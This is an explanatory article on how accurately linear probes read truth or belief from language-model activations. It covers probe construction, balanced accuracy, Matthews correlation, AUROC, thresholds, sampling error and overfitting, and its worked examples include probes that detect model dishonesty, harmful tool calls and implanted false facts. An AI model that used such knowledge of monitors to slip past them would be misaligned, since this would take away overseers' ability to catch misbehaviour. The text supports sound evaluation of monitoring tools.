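# How accurate a linear probe must be before it can be said to read a language model's beliefs

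## What is a linear probe, and what claims are made from it?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, that property is often truth. The probe takes the numbers inside the model after it processes a sentence such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and predicts whether the sentence is true. Researchers have used such probes to say what a model "knows" or "believes", sometimes when the probe is right only 70 to 75 percent of the time.

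### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In Herrmann and Levinstein's description (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024), the model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and changes that vector in a long series of steps called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

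An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) probed two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. A typical truth probe uses one of them. Most researchers take the activation at the end of the statement because information flows only forward through the text, so the activation at "Chicago" cannot reflect the word "Canada" later in the sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this choice. It ran a model on a prompt that ended in a false statement and replaced the activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from a matching prompt that ended in a true statement. Replacements at the statement's last word and full stop were among those that shifted the relative probabilities of the answers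 TRUE and FALSE.

### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark made theirs by filling templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y" with correct and incorrect values. They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial so that the model would very likely know the answers. Otherwise, a poor score might reflect the model's ignorance.

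The researcher then runs the model on every statement and saves the activation at the chosen layer and position. Researchers rarely know the best layer in advance, so a common method is to fit a classifier at each layer and keep the layer that does best on a separate development set. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces factual knowledge from training data to outputs, uses this method. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the truth direction a probe finds changes significantly with the layer and with any instruction to assess correctness.

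Next comes the fitting. In logistic regression, the probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation *x* by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant *b* and squeezes the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Researchers fit the probe by finding the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise the average penalty, which is −log p(true) for each true statement and −log(1 − p(true)) for each false one. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Researchers often add a second penalty, on large weights, to limit overfitting. The language model's own weights do not change during fitting.

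The difference of class means needs no search. If m₁ is the average activation of the true statements and m₀ that of the false ones, then

w = m₁ − m₀ and score(x) = w · (x − m), where m = (m₁ + m₀) / 2

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, divided by the length of *w*, to predict from a question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. The rule can use very little data. For example, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes a correctness direction from fifty labelled examples.

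A made-up case with two coordinates, (u, v), shows both methods at work. Three true statements have activations (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three false ones have (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the direction is (3, 1), the midpoint is (2.5, 1.5), and the score works out as 3u + v − 9. Logistic regression gives a different answer. With only a very light penalty on large weights, and classes that a straight line separates perfectly, it settles on the line with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Here that line is 2u + v = 5.5. Both rules call a statement true when its score is above zero. Four unseen statements then score as follows, with the logistic scores given up to a common positive multiple:

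| Unseen statement | Activation | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | (3.5, 0.5) | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| B (true) | (2, 2) | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| C (false) | (2.5, 0) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| D (false) | (1, 3) | −3.0 | −0.5 |

Accuracy is the share of unseen statements on which the probe's classification matches the label. Logistic regression classifies all four correctly, while the difference of means misclassifies B and scores 75 percent. In practice, researchers set aside part of the data for testing. Marks and Tegmark, for example, trained on a random 80 percent of a dataset and tested on the rest.

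AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5. In the table, A and B both score above C and D under either method, so both probes have an AUROC of 1.0. The probe with 75 percent accuracy only has a badly placed threshold, and a threshold of −1.2 would have classified every statement correctly. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) prefer AUROC in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* because no single threshold is comparable between fitting methods or datasets. Classifying a single statement still requires a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on one dataset will suit another.

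### Why the probe is usually linear

A flexible classifier might compute a property from other information in the activation. A linear classifier is much less able to do this, so its success suggests that the model already represents the property in an accessible form. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this reasoning, including the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose a linear probe to test whether correctness corresponds to a single direction in the activations, accepting that another classifier might score higher. Their probe performed robustly with as few as 160 training examples.

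Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against preferring linear probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and better probes give tighter bounds, so they recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. For example, in *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a reasoning model's final answer while the model was still writing out its reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, but attention probes, which learn a weighted average over many token positions before classifying, succeeded.

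### From thermometers to beliefs

Belinkov dates the first studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probes" for linear classifiers attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They were studying image classification rather than belief, and they compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the deepest point they measured, which showed that the layers gradually made image categories easier to separate with a linear rule.

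Over the following years, researchers applied probes to language networks, mostly to look for grammar. Belinkov found that these researchers took good performance to show the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining those terms. Researchers began probing for truth in 2022 and 2023, with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) followed by work from Azaria and Mitchell, Marks and Tegmark, and others. The vocabulary then changed, because people make many more claims about what a model thinks from a probe for truth than from a probe for nouns.

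### Decodable, computed, believed

Saying that a model "internally represents" the truth of a statement may mean only that a probe can decode from the model's activations whether the statement is true. It may also mean that the model computed whether the statement is true, or that the activations encode the model's own stance on the statement and this stance guides its output. Writers often switch between these claims, though each requires different evidence.

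The claim that a property is decodable requires the least evidence. A property is decodable when a probe predicts it from activations better than a stated baseline, so a score on unseen statements and a suitable baseline are enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this kind of probing to a philosophical tradition in which representing something means carrying information about it. The tradition's standard example is smoke, which carries information about fire whether or not anything uses that information.

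Showing that the model computes a property is harder. A model's activations are a fixed function of its input text, and Pimentel and colleagues prove that they therefore contain no more information about a property than the text does. Alain and Bengio make the same point about images, where processing can lose information but never add it. The layers change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a page of raw computer code for the same image. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. Similarly, a reader who knows some geography can tell whether the sentence about Chicago and Canada is true. If the probe succeeds, the model's layers may have supplied that knowledge, or the probe may have found a superficial cue in the wording, such as rarer words in the false statements.

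Telling these apart requires a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the text but not the probed model's activations. A comparison with an untrained copy of the model also helps, because even random layers can improve a linear classifier's accuracy. In Alain and Bengio's small digit-recognition network, probe error fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers before any training. Such comparisons are easy to overlook. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a truth classifier that reaches 94 percent accuracy on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" by the early to middle layers. That may be correct, but the accuracy alone would not rule out that the classifier detects something that merely correlates with truth in the test statements.

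A claim about belief adds two more requirements. The first is that the probe must track what the model believes even when that belief is false. A probe fitted to true and false labels learns to predict whether statements are actually true, so if the model has absorbed a popular misconception, a probe that read its belief correctly would be scored as wrong. Only statements on which the model and the facts disagree can show whether the probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts.

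The model must also use the information the probe reads. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information in its predictions. Use is one of the philosopher Harding's three criteria for representation, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025). Herrmann and Levinstein also include it in their requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

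A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much shifting activations along its direction changes the model's output. Marks and Tegmark fitted two probes to statements about cities, one by logistic regression and one by difference of means, and the two classified a set of Spanish–English translation statements about equally well. They then shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false translation statements along each probe's direction. The effect was 0.13 for the logistic regression probe and 0.77 for the difference-of-means probe, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

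### How a score becomes a statement about belief

Burns and colleagues tried to find "implicit, internal 'beliefs' or 'knowledge'" without using labels. Their method looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, and pushes those probabilities away from one half. On balanced two-way questions it averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. These averages include tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, where "belief" only loosely describes what the probe recovers. Their better evidence came from a model called UnifiedQA. When they placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the probe was evidently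 not just repeating the output. It remained unclear whether the model used what the probe found.

Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions from the gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, report a 40-point difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and call it a gap between "knowing" and "telling". But their probe judged existing answers, after training on thousands of labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the model had to write its own. Part of the gap may come from that difference in task. Azaria and Mitchell write of statements that the model "believes" are true. Their classifier is a small non-linear network with an average accuracy of 71 to 83 percent, depending on the model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional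 Language Statistics* (2024), a review of deception research, cites their 71 percent against 53 percent for prompting as a sign that the model has latent information it does not fully use.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in a model, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. They then applied a truth probe to pairs of statements, one matching the false fact and one the real fact. Their "implanted belief rate" is the share of pairs in which the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true one as false. Unlike most users of probes, they also tested how the model behaved. When they implanted the facts only with a persuasive prompt, the rate was high for most facts, so by this measure the model believed them. But the prompted model often abandoned those facts when a second model argued against them over several turns.

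## What does 70 to 75 percent accuracy mean when classes are unequal?

A probe with 72 percent accuracy may separate true statements from false ones fairly well or hardly at all. Accuracy counts correct classifications without regard to class, so its meaning depends on the proportion of true and false statements in the test set.

Suppose a test set contains 700 true statements and 300 false ones, and a probe classifies 72 percent of them correctly. Labeling every statement true, without using the activations, would be 70 percent accurate. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, and the probe beats it by only two points. If the test set instead had 500 statements of each kind, the majority baseline would be 50 percent, and the same 72 percent would beat it by 22 points.

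### The confusion matrix and balanced accuracy

A confusion matrix counts the test items by their actual class and by the class the probe gave them. Here is one that fits the 700 true and 300 false statements:

| | Classified as true | Classified as false |
|---|---|---|
| 700 true statements | 630 | 70 |
| 300 false statements | 210 | 90 |

The probe classifies 720 of the 1,000 statements correctly, but it is right on 90 percent of the true statements and only 30 percent of the false ones. Most of its accuracy comes from classifying 840 of the statements as true, the more common class.

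Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, which for this probe is (90 + 30) / 2 = 60 percent. Always guessing the same one of two classes gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, because the guess is right for all of one class and none of the other. This probe is therefore 10 points better than a constant guess, though a reader might infer a gain of 22 points from its raw accuracy.

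Another probe could also reach 72 percent by classifying 504 of the 700 true statements and 216 of the 300 false ones correctly. That is 72 percent of each class, so its balanced accuracy is also 72 percent. This probe is much better at recognising false statements, yet it too beats the majority baseline by only two points. A small margin over that baseline is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a probe is poor. With these class sizes, an accuracy of 72 percent can correspond to a balanced accuracy anywhere from 53 to 80 percent, and readers need the accuracy on each class or the full confusion matrix to work out the actual figure.

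Balanced accuracy can mislead too, because it doesn't show how a probe's errors are divided between the classes. A probe that is right on 60 percent of each class gets the same 60 percent as the lopsided probe above. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports on a hallucination detector that performed poorly on one kind of hallucination. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its accuracy fell from 70 to 43 percent on the positive class and rose from 58 to 77 percent on the negative class, but its balanced accuracy fell only from 64 to 60 percent.

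Balanced accuracy also gives a tiny class the same weight as a huge one. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model was about to make a harmful call to a software tool. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the validation set held 2,560 responses, of which two were harmful. On that set, a probe that caught both harmful responses and misclassified 160 harmless ones would have an accuracy of 94 percent, well below the majority baseline of 99.9 percent, but a balanced accuracy of 97 percent. If it missed one of the two harmful responses, its balanced accuracy would drop to 72 percent, so sampling error could easily distort the result. Bonás and colleagues warn that having only two harmful responses limits the set's reliability.

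### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient summarises the whole confusion matrix in one number. It is the ordinary correlation between the labels and the classifications when both are coded as 0 or 1. If TP and FN are the numbers of true statements classified as true and as false, and TN and FP are the numbers of false statements classified as false and as true, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

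A perfect probe scores 1, a probe whose classifications are unrelated to the labels scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The formula gives 0/0 for a constant guess, which is counted as 0 by convention. The lopsided probe scores (630 × 90 − 210 × 70) / √(840 × 700 × 300 × 160) = 42,000 / 168,000 = 0.25. The table compares the lopsided and even-handed probes on both test sets.

| | Lopsided probe, unequal classes | Even-handed probe, unequal classes | Even-handed probe, equal classes |
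|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on true statements | 630 of 700 | 504 of 700 | 360 of 500 |
| Correct on false statements | 90 of 300 | 216 of 300 | 360 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Majority baseline | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The Matthews correlation is on a different scale from accuracy, so the same result can look better or worse depending on which is reported. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), which detects hallucinations from a model's output probabilities rather than its activations, reports an average balanced accuracy of 69.3 percent and an average Matthews correlation of 0.376 for the same classifications. These figures are consistent, since with equal classes and equal error rates the Matthews correlation is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, or 0.386 here.

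Unlike balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation falls as one class becomes rarer, even if the probe's error rates stay the same. A probe that is right on 72 percent of each class scores 0.44 with 500 statements of each kind, but only 0.21 with 950 true statements and 50 false ones. Matthews correlations from test sets with different class proportions are therefore hard to compare. Like balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation also doesn't show which class the probe gets wrong more often.

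### Ranking well and classifying badly

Unlike every measure so far, AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. It is also unaffected by how common each class is. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which probes for errors in tool calls, uses it for this reason to compare models with different error rates. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on class balance. Random scoring gives a value equal to the share of positive cases, so when the probe is looking for the 300 false statements, random scoring would get 0.30, compared with 0.5 for AUROC.

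AUROC values tend to look higher than accuracies for the same probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a formula that helps to translate between them. If the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal classes, the best threshold lies midway between the means and gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2). An accuracy of 72 percent then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, and the range from 70 to 75 percent corresponds to 0.77 to 0.83.

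Under the same assumption, the lopsided probe's accuracies of 90 and 30 percent imply an AUROC of about 0.70. The best possible threshold would raise its balanced accuracy from 60 to about 65 percent, still short of 72, so its threshold explains only part of the gap.

A good threshold can be hard to find because the best one can change with the style of the text. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained truth probes on answers to medical exam questions, with one correct and one wrong answer to each question. On held-out questions in the same textbook style, the probes for four models had accuracies of 64 to 74 percent and AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81. Because the classes were equal, these accuracies were also balanced accuracies. The researchers then rewrote the questions in other styles.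 For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for a patient's wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 did poorly in some of these styles. On colloquial text, the probe for Gemma-2-2B had an AUROC of 0.66 but an accuracy of only 55.5 percent. The best threshold raised accuracy to 64.5 percent, but Mishra and colleagues chose it using the test labels, so a user could not count on reaching that accuracy.

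Averages can hide such failures. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tested them in every other domain. On average, performance fell only slightly across domains, from 0.952 to 0.943 in AUROC and from 0.903 to 0.880 in accuracy. But in the worst cases accuracy fell to 0.556, close to a coin toss. Thresholds set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate gave rates of 26 to 31 percent in the worst twentieth of cases.

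Whether a published result replicates can depend on the choice of threshold. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-implemented an earlier deception probe and could reproduce its reported performance only by copying the released code, which did not set the threshold the way the earlier paper described.

AUROC avoids this problem by not fixing a threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that, for a classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities, AUROC equals an average of the classifier's accuracy over a range of thresholds and class balances. That average can differ from the accuracy at a particular user's threshold and class balance.

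### Accuracy as information

Another way to judge 72 percent is to ask how much the probe's classification reduces uncertainty about the label. Information theory measures this in bits. When true and false statements are equally common, a reader who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about each statement. If the probe is right with probability *a* on both classes, its classification provides

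I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

| Accuracy on each of two equal classes | Information per statement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 72% | 0.145 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

A probe with 72 percent accuracy therefore supplies about a seventh of the information needed to know the label, and one with 95 percent accuracy supplies almost five times as much. Equal gains in accuracy also add more information near the top of the scale. Going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.18 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for going from 70 to 75 percent.

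With 700 true and 300 false statements, a reader who knows the proportions starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each statement, compared with 1 bit when the classes are equal. The even-handed probe removes 0.12 bits of that uncertainty, and the lopsided one removes only 0.04. Always guessing "true" is 70 percent accurate but removes none.

The lopsided probe's confusion matrix shows how little information 0.04 bits is. Of the 840 statements the probe classifies as true, 630 are true, so a "true" classification raises the chance that a statement is true from 70 to 75 percent. Of the 160 it classifies as false, 90 are false, so a "false" classification is correct only slightly more than half the time.

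These figures measure the accuracy of the probe's yes-or-no classifications, not the information in the activation. The probe's score usually contains more information than its classification, since a classification is more likely to be correct when the score is far from the threshold. The activation may contain still more, so a low figure limits only what a user can learn from this probe's classifications.

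### A refusal probe on unequal classes

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports enough detail to apply all of these measures to a real probe. Kazei asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 784 factual questions. It failed to answer 549 of them correctly, refusing 147 and giving wrong answers to 402. For these 549 questions, a linear probe had to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, using the activation at the end of the question, before the model began its reply.

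The probe's accuracy was 89.4 percent. Always predicting a wrong answer would have scored 73.2 percent, so the classes were even less equal than in the 700 to 300 example. The confusion matrix shows that the probe did not simply favour the common class:

| | Predicted wrong answer | Predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 402 wrong answers | 369 | 33 |
| 147 refusals | 25 | 122 |

The probe correctly classified 92 percent of the wrong answers and 83 percent of the refusals, for a balanced accuracy of 87.4 percent. Its AUROC was 0.944. If the scores in each class were normally distributed, that would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 87 percent at the best threshold, so the threshold used was close to the best. The counts also give a Matthews correlation of 0.74 and 0.38 bits of information out of a possible 0.84. By every measure, this probe separates its classes far better than any of the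 72 percent probes. However, it predicts what the model is about to do, not whether a statement is true.

Kazei ran the same test on two other models, and raw accuracy would rank the three in a misleading order.

| Model | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Gain in points | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 91.9% | 3.9 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 73.2% | 16.2 | 60% |
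| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 53.6% | 30.3 | 65% |

Llama has the highest accuracy and the smallest gain. Of the questions it could not answer about events after its training data ended, it refused nearly all, so a baseline that always predicts refusal is 91.9 percent accurate and leaves at most 8.1 points to gain. The last column corrects for this limit by dividing the gain by the baseline's error rate. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them narrows. By this measure, the probes with 72 percent accuracy remove 7 percent of the baseline's errors on the unequal classes and 44 percent on the equal ones.

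### Unequal classes in the training data

Class proportions matter in training as well as in testing, mainly because they shift the probe's boundary between true and false. Logistic regression estimates the probability of each class, and this estimate depends partly on how common the class was in the training data. If 70 percent of the training statements were true, an activation equally typical of true and false statements gets a probability of about 0.7 of being true, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 will classify it as true.

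Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, and a threshold midway between the class means classifies 72 percent of each class correctly. Training on 700 true and 300 false statements moves the threshold about 0.7 standard deviations towards the mean of the false class. The probe then classifies 90 percent of the true statements and 44 percent of the false ones correctly. On a test set with the same proportions, its accuracy rises from 72 to 77 percent, while its balanced accuracy falls from 72 to 67 percent. Its AUROC remains 0.80 because its direction has not changed.

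Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a whole language model rather than a probe. The model had to decide when to speak in a group conversation, which was appropriate at about 13 percent of moments. As they raised the share of such moments in the training data from 13 to 50 percent, the model's macro-F1, a score that weights both classes equally, fell from 0.455 to 0.357. But AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks the moments, was 0.66 after training on the 50 percent mixture and 0.637 for the original model, a difference well within the margin of error. Training left the ranking about as good as before and mostly made the model speak too often.

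Researchers can keep class proportions from moving the threshold in several ways. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) discards examples of the common class until both classes are the same size, in both the training and test data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) collects 5,000 examples of each class from the start. Researchers can also keep all the data and penalize errors on the rare class more heavily. The difference of class means with a midpoint threshold needs no such correction, because each mean is calculated separately and class proportions don't affect the midpoint.

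Reweighting has less effect on how well a probe ranks examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted training for probes that detect unsafe content. Weighting changed AUROC by between −2.1 and +0.4 points across four comparisons, lowering it in three.

Discarding data can harm a probe when one class is very rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem because a developer may have only a few confirmed cases of a model misbehaving, alongside thousands of normal ones. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, pairing a small number of positive examples with either an equal number of negative examples or a larger set of 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They tested every probe on equal numbers of positive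 and negative cases, so a probe could not gain from favouring the common class.

With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The share of positive cases they caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. The benefit did not clearly carry over from email spam to text-message spam, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share caught fell by 3.1 percentage points.

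The benefit in these results may come from the extra data rather than the imbalance itself. A balanced training set with five positive examples has only five negative ones, so the larger set also gives the probe many more normal examples to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the rare class more heavily when fitting their linear probes. Their results support keeping the extra negatives when positives are scarce, and correcting for the imbalance in the penalty and the test set.

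### More than two classes

A baseline of 50 percent applies only when there are two classes. Random guessing among *K* equally common classes gives an accuracy of 1/*K*, which is 33 percent for three classes and 20 percent for five. If the classes are unequal, the majority baseline is the largest class's share of the examples. Guessing the same class every time gives a balanced accuracy of 1/*K*, whatever the class sizes.

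Classes can also be unequal when a truth probe is tested on statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model can know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, created such statements by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their dataset of medical statements has 2,961 true statements, 2,942 false ones and 1,000 in this third class, which gives a majority baseline of 43 percent. A probe that sorted the true and false statements perfectly but never used the third class would have an accuracy of 86 percent on the full dataset. Its balanced accuracy would be only 67 percent, because that measure gives each class equal weight and the probe would get every statement in the third class wrong.

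Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found errors of this kind in practice. They gave several standard two-class probes a rule for answering "neither" when the evidence was unclear, but the probes still often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. They scored their probes with a version of the Matthews correlation that handles three classes.

A probe with modest accuracy over many classes can provide more information than one with higher accuracy over two. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to tell which of five kinds of contribution a conversation needed, such as a factual correction or a definition. Its balanced accuracy was 50.6 percent before the model began to reason. If the classes are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, the probe provides about 0.33 bits of information, more than twice what a 72 percent probe provides on two equally common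 classes. Probes fitted to shuffled labels reached about 29 percent, however, so the nominal chance level of 20 percent is too low a baseline. By the end of the model's reasoning, the real probe's balanced accuracy had fallen to 33.5 percent, only slightly above the shuffled-label result.

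## Could the score come from chance, overfitting or picking the best layer?

A probe's accuracy on a test set estimates how often it would be right on new statements of the same kind. The estimate depends partly on which statements happen to be in the test set. It also tends to be too high if the training data included those statements or close variants of them, or if the researcher tried many layers and reported the best score.

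### The margin of error

If a probe's true accuracy is *a* and the *n* test statements are independent of one another, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For 72 percent accuracy on 1,000 statements, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 0.0142, so the interval runs from about 69 to 75 percent. For the same accuracy on 50 statements, it runs from about 60 to 84 percent.

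With 1,000 statements and equal classes, 72 percent is far above what lucky guessing would produce. With 700 true and 300 false statements, the interval around 72 percent includes the majority baseline of 70 percent. The lopsided probe described earlier differs from a constant guess of "true" only on the 160 statements it classifies as false, where it is right on 90 and the constant guess is right on the other 70. Tossing a fair coin 160 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 13 percent of the time, so this result does not establish that the probe is more accurate than the constant guess. However, the probe's Matthews correlation of 0.25 is about eight standard errors above zero, which establishes that its classifications are related to the truth.

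Neuroscientists ran into the problem of small test sets earlier, when they began training classifiers on recordings of brain activity. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 datasets of random numbers, divided each into arbitrary classes and trained several kinds of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 samples, some classifiers reached 70 percent accuracy on two classes, even though there was no real difference between the classes. They got similar results with real brain recordings made just before a stimulus, which could not reveal what the stimulus would be.

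Combrisson and Jerbi used the binomial distribution, which describes the number of correct guesses in a series of coin tosses, to calculate the accuracy that a classifier must exceed on two equal classes:

| Samples | Threshold for p < 0.05 | Threshold for p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57.0% |

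Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. Every item is used for testing, but the number of items stays the same. In Combrisson and Jerbi's simulations, chance scores varied about as much with ten folds as with five, and repeating the procedure 20 times barely reduced the variation. Leaving out one item at a time increased it. Cross-validation also violates the binomial formula's assumption that test results are independent, because each item is also used to train the classifiers tested on other items. The resulting p-values can be too small, especially with fewer than 100 samples.

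### Related statements carry less information

Statements generated from the same template are not independent. A probe that misclassifies one statement about chemical elements is more likely to misclassify others. If each template supplies *m* statements, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two statements from the same template, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

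Suppose the 1,000 test statements come from 25 templates with 40 statements each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 4.9, or about 204, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 6. If ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 49 and the margin nearly 13 points. Adding more statements to the same templates has little effect, because with ρ at 0.1 the effective sample size for 25 templates can't exceed 250.

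A cluster bootstrap estimates the margin of error without a separate estimate of ρ. The researcher draws 25 templates from the original 25 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps all 40 statements from each draw. The researcher then computes the probe's accuracy on this resample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the accuracies. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this method, resampling whole questions rather than single answers, for a probe that judges several answers to each question.

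Resampling can fail when one class is very rare. In one evaluation by Bonás and colleagues, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained only one class, so balanced accuracy was undefined for them.

### Why training accuracy shows nothing

An activation with 4,096 coordinates gives a linear probe 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust, or 4,097 numbers in all. This is enough to fit a few thousand statements perfectly, whatever their labels. The proof is a counting theorem named after the information theorist Thomas Cover. For *N* points and *D* adjustable numbers, it gives the number of ways to divide the points into two classes that a linear classifier can separate without error:

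C(N, D) = 2 × [the sum, for k from 0 to D − 1, of the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1]

The points must be in general position, which for points on a plane means that no three lie on a line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the existing points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that boundary puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so

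C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1)

A line on a plane has two weights and a constant, so *D* is 3. Three points can be labelled in 8 ways, and a line can separate the two classes in all 8. With four points, a line can separate the classes in 14 of the 16 labellings, and with six points, in 32 of 64, or half.

A linear probe with *D* parameters, including the bias, can separate every labelling of up to *D* points, half of the labellings of 2*D* points, and almost none when there are many more points. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, *D* is 4,097 and 2*D* is 8,194. A probe trained on 2,000 statements could therefore reach 100 percent training accuracy even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

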